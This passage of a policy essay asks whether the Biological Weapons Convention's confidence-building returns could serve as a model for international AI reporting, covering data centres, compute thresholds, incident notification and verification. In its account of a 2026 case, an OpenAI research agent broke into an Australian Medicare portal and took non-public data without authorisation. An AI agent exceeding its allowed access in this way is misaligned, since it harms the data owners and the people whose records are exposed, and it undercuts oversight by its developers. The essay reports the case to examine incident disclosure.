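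At the UN, governments have discussed AI CBMs mostly in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. The group's chair put CBMs on the timetable in 2023 and 2024. But Puscas found in 2024 that governments had not yet discussed at any length what such measures would contain or who would take part. They had argued mainly about whether CBMs should come before a treaty or alongside one, apparently with little reference to the biological returns.

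## Which features would carry over to AI

A state could adapt most of the biological forms to AI. The pairings below illustrate how, though no government has proposed them. The last column matters because nobody checks the returns, and a rival will more readily believe an entry it can compare with its own observations.

| Biological form | Nearest AI item | What a rival could check from outside |
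|---|---|---|
| A, part 1: maximum-containment laboratories | Large data centres | Location, size and rough power supply, but not what the chips are doing |
| A, part 2: biodefence programmes | Military AI programmes | Published budgets and contracts, but little about the software |
| B: unusual outbreaks | Serious AI incidents | Only those that victims notice |
| C: publication policy | Policy on publishing AI research | What researchers publish, but not what they hold back |
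| E: laws and regulations | Laws on AI development, security and exports | The text of the laws, but much less about enforcement |
| F: past weapons programmes | Retired military or hazardous AI projects | Almost nothing |
| G: vaccine factories | Chip factories and total computing capacity | The factories and part of the trade in chips |

Data centres and chip factories are the easiest items to check because they are big enough for satellites to photograph. But a photograph seldom shows what a building is for. In 2024, satellite images showed a major expansion at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historic links to biological weapons. As NTI recounts, the images caused international concern but could not show whether the new buildings were for weapons work.

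A data centre is just as ambiguous, because the same buildings could house companies that use their computing power very differently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give two sample disclosures for an AI company. In one, the company spends 66 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable, and in the other it spends 20 per cent.

Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, explain why this happens. They distinguish a state's capacity (its facilities, equipment, staff and money), its capability (the knowledge to use them for weapons) and its intent. Capacity is the easiest to observe and intent the hardest. Capability is difficult to declare in AI because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. A government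 could therefore submit a declaration in good faith and still leave out the most important fact.

Governments would mostly have to trust what others declared on a form about military AI. Puscas suggests a more modest measure, in which governments publish the steps they follow when they review AI weapons for legality, without the sensitive details. Some of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought that an account of how a government applies its laws would reassure others more than the lists of laws in the Convention's current forms. An AI form could start with that kind of account.

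Form F, which covers past programmes, would carry over least well. Britain could declare its wartime anthrax and say it had destroyed the stock. A government that had deleted a dangerous model could say so too, but it could not show that it had kept no copy. It is also unclear which past AI projects a state would need to declare, since no treaty makes any of them illegal.

### An AI incident on the biological calendar

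Incident reports are a natural AI counterpart to Form B, but an annual deadline suits them badly, as a case from Australia shows.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later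 that month.

If governments had exchanged this information only through an annual return, the incident would have belonged in the return for 2026, due by 15 April 2027, which is 300 days after the breach and about seven months after OpenAI's email. The weakness in the portal could have gone unfixed until then. An annual return can explain an event that has already worried people, but it is too slow to warn the owner of a vulnerable server.

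A duty to notify promptly would have removed only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have saved about four weeks, and only better monitoring inside the company could have saved the rest. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

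The government's handling added further delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. The Biological Weapons Convention's system could help here, because each state names a national contact point. UN talks on cybersecurity have taken the idea further and, according to Puscas, encourage states to name technical, policy and diplomatic contacts and to practise using them in exercises.

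An AI form would also have to specify who must report. Under Form B, a state reports outbreaks on its own territory. In the Medicare case, the server was Australian, the developer was American, and the company knew first. The developer's government would be a sensible choice because it can compel the company to speak, but it may also want to protect the company or avoid embarrassment. An annual return could still follow the prompt notices, so that other states can see whether the same kind of failure recurs.

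### Measures that go out of date

Officials can fill in forms more easily when they have something to count. The biological forms cover maximum-containment laboratories and their floor space, although much dangerous work needs neither high containment nor much room. In AI, the obvious thing to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a very large training run because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

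In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A form that listed only models above that threshold would have missed most of a leading company's releases.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Such agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models having used more compute. In that case, the threshold would still catch the strongest models but miss others not far behind them.

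Lowering the threshold would cover more models and require much more paperwork. The experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed saw the same difficulty in biology, where a country with a large research sector might find it prohibitively hard to list every laboratory below level 4. Some preferred that countries describe their research programmes rather than list more laboratories.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore make a model much more useful, or more dangerous,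 without changing its pretraining loss.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has three more measurements: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are closer to what a worried rival would want to know, but only someone inside the company can measure them. Even with inside access, the answer may be unclear. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up research there, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

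The AI measures that outsiders can observe most easily tend to track the danger less closely. Biology has the same trade-off, but the Convention's forms mostly cover things a visitor could count.

### How AI differs from biology

The biggest difference is that an AI exchange would have no general ban behind it. Puscas asks of AI measures, "Build confidence about what exactly?" Readers of a biological return want to know whether a laboratory is making weapons, which the Convention forbids. A truthful entry about a huge new data centre would not give a rival similar reassurance, because the data centre is legal and may be what the rival fears.

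Delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop raised the related problem that AI has no agreed definition. Others replied that governments had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. This suggests that measures about conduct can work without an agreed definition, since notice of a launch is useful whatever the satellite is for. The space example is weaker support for an inventory of programmes, because states have to agree on what to include.

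Most of the relevant facts also belong to private companies. A biological contact point may struggle to get answers from a university, but an AI contact point would be asking companies for information their competitors would pay a lot for. Companies may act before governments do. UNIDIR's specialists told Puscas that talks between states on outer space stalled over secrecy, and commercial operators began to define good practice themselves. AI companies have made a small start of this kind. When OpenAI published the record of its pretraining loss, Kaplan published Anthropic's in response, though companies rarely share such data.

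Secrecy would limit what companies or governments put in a return. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its publication could speed up other developers. The company had agreed to that assessment and kept the right to redact the published report. A government would presumably withhold more from a military rival, particularly if the return could help the rival choose targets for hacking.

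AI also changes faster than diplomats revise reporting forms. The Convention's forms were last revised in 2011, and even an AI form written in 2021 would predate ChatGPT.

Two other differences might make an AI exchange easier. Few states and companies can build the most advanced models, so a useful exchange could begin with the United States and China and need only two languages. The largest computing sites are also hard to hide. But both advantages depend on advanced AI remaining expensive. If developers need less compute for the same result, more states will be able to build the most advanced models, and to do so in less conspicuous buildings.

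### Choices for an AI return

A legal duty to file would leave reluctant governments with less of an excuse not to. But it would take longer to negotiate, the negotiations might fail, and a duty does not guarantee compliance. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for inspections and data exchanges, but Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February.

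Voluntary measures are even easier to abandon, though UNIDIR's specialists had seen stern political reactions when states abruptly dropped long-standing reporting habits. For AI, governments could agree to exchange returns voluntarily, while each passed a domestic law requiring its companies to supply the information. Such a law would give the national contact point the legal power that many contact points for the biological measures lack, though a government could still decide not to send the return.

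Limiting the exchange to a few states would make it quicker to start and leave officials with fewer returns to read. Several delegates at the UNIDIR workshop objected that small groups develop local standards they cannot later extend to everyone, and that malicious actors can move to countries outside the rules. States outside the group would also have little reason to accept forms they did not help write.

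The nuclear agency's board is a possible compromise. According to Wasil and colleagues, it reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. An AI exchange could give the leading states similar weight in its decisions and require detailed reports only from countries with large computing capacity. Other countries could file a single page on their laws, contact points and incidents.

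Public returns would let outside researchers do the analysis that governments neglect. Publication is riskier in AI than in biology, because an incident report might describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Governments could publish most of a return and restrict the rest. Some delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they would like to do this in biology.

Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR could not publish what the company redacted, but it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. States could usefully do the same by listing the items they withhold, so that nobody mistakes a gap for "nothing to declare". Some governments would refuse, since even the list might reveal something sensitive.

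An AI exchange could let its support office summarise returns, record changes from year to year and compare entries with public information, which the convention's office has no power to do. Shearer and colleagues suggest that in biology a group of states or a civil society organisation could also do this work. Any such body for AI would have to compete with companies for people who understand the technology, and a state that dislikes its conclusions will accuse it of bias. Limiting it to factual summaries would reduce that risk but make its work less useful.

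A right to ask questions would help a reader of a declaration who cannot tell a mistake from concealment. Governments may fear that questions will turn into an audit, as in biology, and AI companies would fear that rivals were using them to learn trade secrets. The first START treaty shows that a forum for questions can work between adversaries. Wasil and colleagues describe a joint commission that met several times a year, usually in private, and held special sessions when either side requested one. The two countries settled their disputes over that treaty through the commission and ordinary diplomacy. Such a forum depends on both governments continuing to attend, and by January 2023 the commission under New START had not met for more than a year.

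If states regularly revised the form they use to report on AI, they would be less likely to spend decades reporting the wrong things. But each revision would reopen old arguments, make figures harder to compare from year to year, and give small ministries new forms to learn. States could keep a short set of core questions fixed, such as the location of large data centres, and let a technical group update the rest every year or two without waiting for consensus. Governments would have to trust that group with real power, which the parties to the Convention have never given their support unit.

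The last choice is how far to go beyond self-reporting. Stiefel and colleagues list options for biology short of full verification, including voluntary peer review, remote monitoring, visits with standard sampling procedures, and joint assessments of compliance. These measures address the most common complaint about the returns, that nobody checks them. They also cost more and expose more secrets, and a visitor to a biology laboratory may still not be able to tell what its owners intend.

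AI has some possible equivalents. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log how they use their chips and disclose the totals, with auditors checking the logs. They judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, but an error of that size could still conceal a substantial project at a company with enough chips.

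These schemes mostly concern what a company tells the public or its own government. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company, and the reverse is also true. To build confidence between the two governments, the evaluators would have to include people whom the rival government trusts. That would make the exchange much more like the foreign inspections that voluntary returns let states avoid.
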